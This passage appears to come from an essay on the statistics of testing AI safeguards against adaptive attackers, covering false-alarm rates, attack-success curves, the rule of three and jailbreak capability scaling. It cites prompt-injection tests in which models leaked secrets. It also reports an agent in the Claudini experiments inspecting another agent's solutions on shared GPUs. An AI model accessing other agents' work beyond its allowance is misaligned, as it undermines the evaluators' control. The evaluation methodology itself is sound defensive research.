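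A detection rate is much easier to interpret alongside a false-alarm rate. For example, Draganov and colleagues set the threshold of one defense so that it would flag 5% of a clean public dataset. The harmless datasets used to measure false alarms should include odd ones, such as lists of numbers or archaic vocabulary, because an overcautious forecaster would reject these.

Some forecasts will take too much compute to attack properly, for instance if each verdict requires several long proxy runs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that it did not run an adaptive test on one of its defenses for this reason. Reporting that the test is missing is more useful than reporting a good result on fixed data.

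### Why the result should be a curve

A single success rate depends heavily on when the test stopped. In the prompt-injection tests with the persistent AI attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all its secrets, but took longer. Stopping the test at ten rounds would have made Claude look more secure, when the main difference was how long the attack took.

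It's tempting to calculate the whole curve from one long campaign. If n independent attempts include c successes, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in 100 attempts, this gives about 19% for ten attempts. But suppose the successes were the 99th and 100th attempts, and came from what the designer had learned in the first 98. Then the chance of success in the first ten may be close to zero, and the chance in the next ten may be close to one. The formula treats the attempts as interchangeable, and for an adaptive designer they aren't. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, accordingly counts an adaptive attack with many passes as one trial with its own fixed budget.

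### What 300 failures prove

Let p be the probability that a campaign succeeds. If n campaigns are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300,

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If each campaign's chance of success, p, were 1% or more, the evaluator would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 campaigns. So 300 failures in a row put p below 1% with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n, where n is the number of campaigns, all failed. A single success among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

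Much smaller rates are impractical to test for. Setting an upper limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success, as with the runs on clean data for certificates. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers to a well-known set of 313 test prompts 73% of the time.

Campaigns also cost far more than prompts. At the rates in the Anthropic experiments, 500 attempts cost about $3,200 in model fees, so 300 campaigns of that size would cost nearly $1 million, excluding GPUs. Showing that p is below one in a million would take three million campaigns and nearly $10 billion.

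Each trial here is a whole campaign. If one designer makes 300 attempts and learns from each, that is one trial, and its failure establishes almost nothing about p. For the same reason, we can't apply the rule of three to the 15,000 attacks that the output filter survived and conclude that its failure rate is below 0.02%. Published safety results are often unclear about what counts as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report zero or near-zero rates. One of OpenAI's figures came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 tries at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked. The number of trials means something different in each case, and none of these numbers can simply go into the formula above.

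The campaigns also have to be isolated from each other. During the *Claudini* experiments, one agent noticed that another was using the same GPUs, looked at the other agent's solutions, and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

Even with perfect isolation, the 1% limit holds only for that test designer, with that budget, against that version of the forecaster. If all 300 campaigns use copies of one AI model, any strategy the model never generates will go untested. Splitting the campaigns equally among three different designers would cover more strategies, but even if every campaign failed, the limit on each designer's success rate would rise to 3%.

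The miss probability of a particular dataset is easier to measure. Once a campaign has found a promising harmful dataset, the evaluator can run the forecast on it repeatedly, with new secrets each time, and count how often the dataset passes. The largest miss probability over all harmful datasets, d, must be at least as high as this dataset's. There is no similar way to get an upper limit on d, because some dataset that nobody has found may pass more often.

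### Can a weaker designer stand in for a stronger one?

If a weak test designer defeats a forecaster, a stronger one could too, but a weak designer's failure is much harder to interpret because a stronger one might have succeeded. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak each other in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If the same is true of forecasting, a forecaster built on a strong model may do very well against a weaker test designer and badly against an equally capable one.

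Evaluators can partly make up for a test designer's lack of ability by giving it advantages that a real designer wouldn't have, such as access to the forecaster's secrets (its random seed, for example), ten times the compute, or help from human experts. A forecaster that still predicts accurately has some margin against more capable designers, though nobody knows how much extra capability an advantage like knowing the seed is equivalent to.

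Another option is to measure the trend and extend it. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the success of jailbreaks from the difference in capability between attacker and target. Suppose that three test designers, each more capable than the last, succeed in 0.1%, 1% and 9% of campaigns. The odds rise about tenfold each time, so if the trend continues, the next designer will succeed in about half of campaigns. A developer who had tested only the weakest designer would not have known how close that success rate was.

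Fitting such a curve requires some successes by the designer, and a good forecaster may allow too few. The evaluator could weaken the forecaster, for example by using one proxy run instead of seven, and measure the trend on that version. But this assumes that the full version would follow the same trend.

The trend could also break. In *Claudini*, GPT-5.5 did worse overall than two of the other three agents, but within eight attempts it found a shortcut to the practice task that none of the others did. A smooth curve through the agents' overall scores wouldn't have predicted which of them would find it. Extrapolation is more reliable when only the amount of use changes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small tests to predict how the risk of rare failures grows when a model answers many more queries. It assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, which may be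 roughly true of ordinary users, but an adaptive designer would deliberately violate that assumption.

### Learning from the failures

The datasets that the forecaster misses are the most valuable result of the test. Its developer can use them to improve it, but defenses that learn from past attacks have a poor record against new ones. Three of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested had learned from examples of earlier attacks, and new attacks succeeded against them between 96% and 100% of the time. The image defense that kept 47% accuracy also trains on attacks, but it generates new ones against the current model throughout training. A forecaster's developer could similarly run new campaigns after every change, instead of adding each failure to a list. These campaigns have to be strong. Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers that combined a new defense with this kind of training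 were often easier to fool than those that used the training alone, because the attacks used in training were too weak.

Holding back some of the failures by kind rather than at random also helps. If the campaigns found six kinds of harmful data that get past the forecaster, the developer could improve it using four of them and test it on the other two. If it then catches 95% of new datasets of the four familiar kinds but only 10% of the others, it has mainly learned to recognize those four, which an adaptive designer will avoid. A random split would have hidden this by putting all six kinds in both the training and test sets. The developer also has to count false alarms again, since the easiest way to catch a new kind of data is to refuse everything that resembles it.

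Repeated revision makes the final statistics less reliable too. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a forecaster, each of which really loses 1% of campaigns, and tests each one with 300 campaigns. The chance that at least one version has a perfect record is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ ≈ 0.63

so the developer will probably have a version that seems to meet the 1% standard, even though none of them is any better than the rest. To keep the overall chance of such a mistake at 5%, each version would need about 600 campaigns without a success. It would be cheaper to pick the best version from the first results and then run 300 new campaigns against that version alone.
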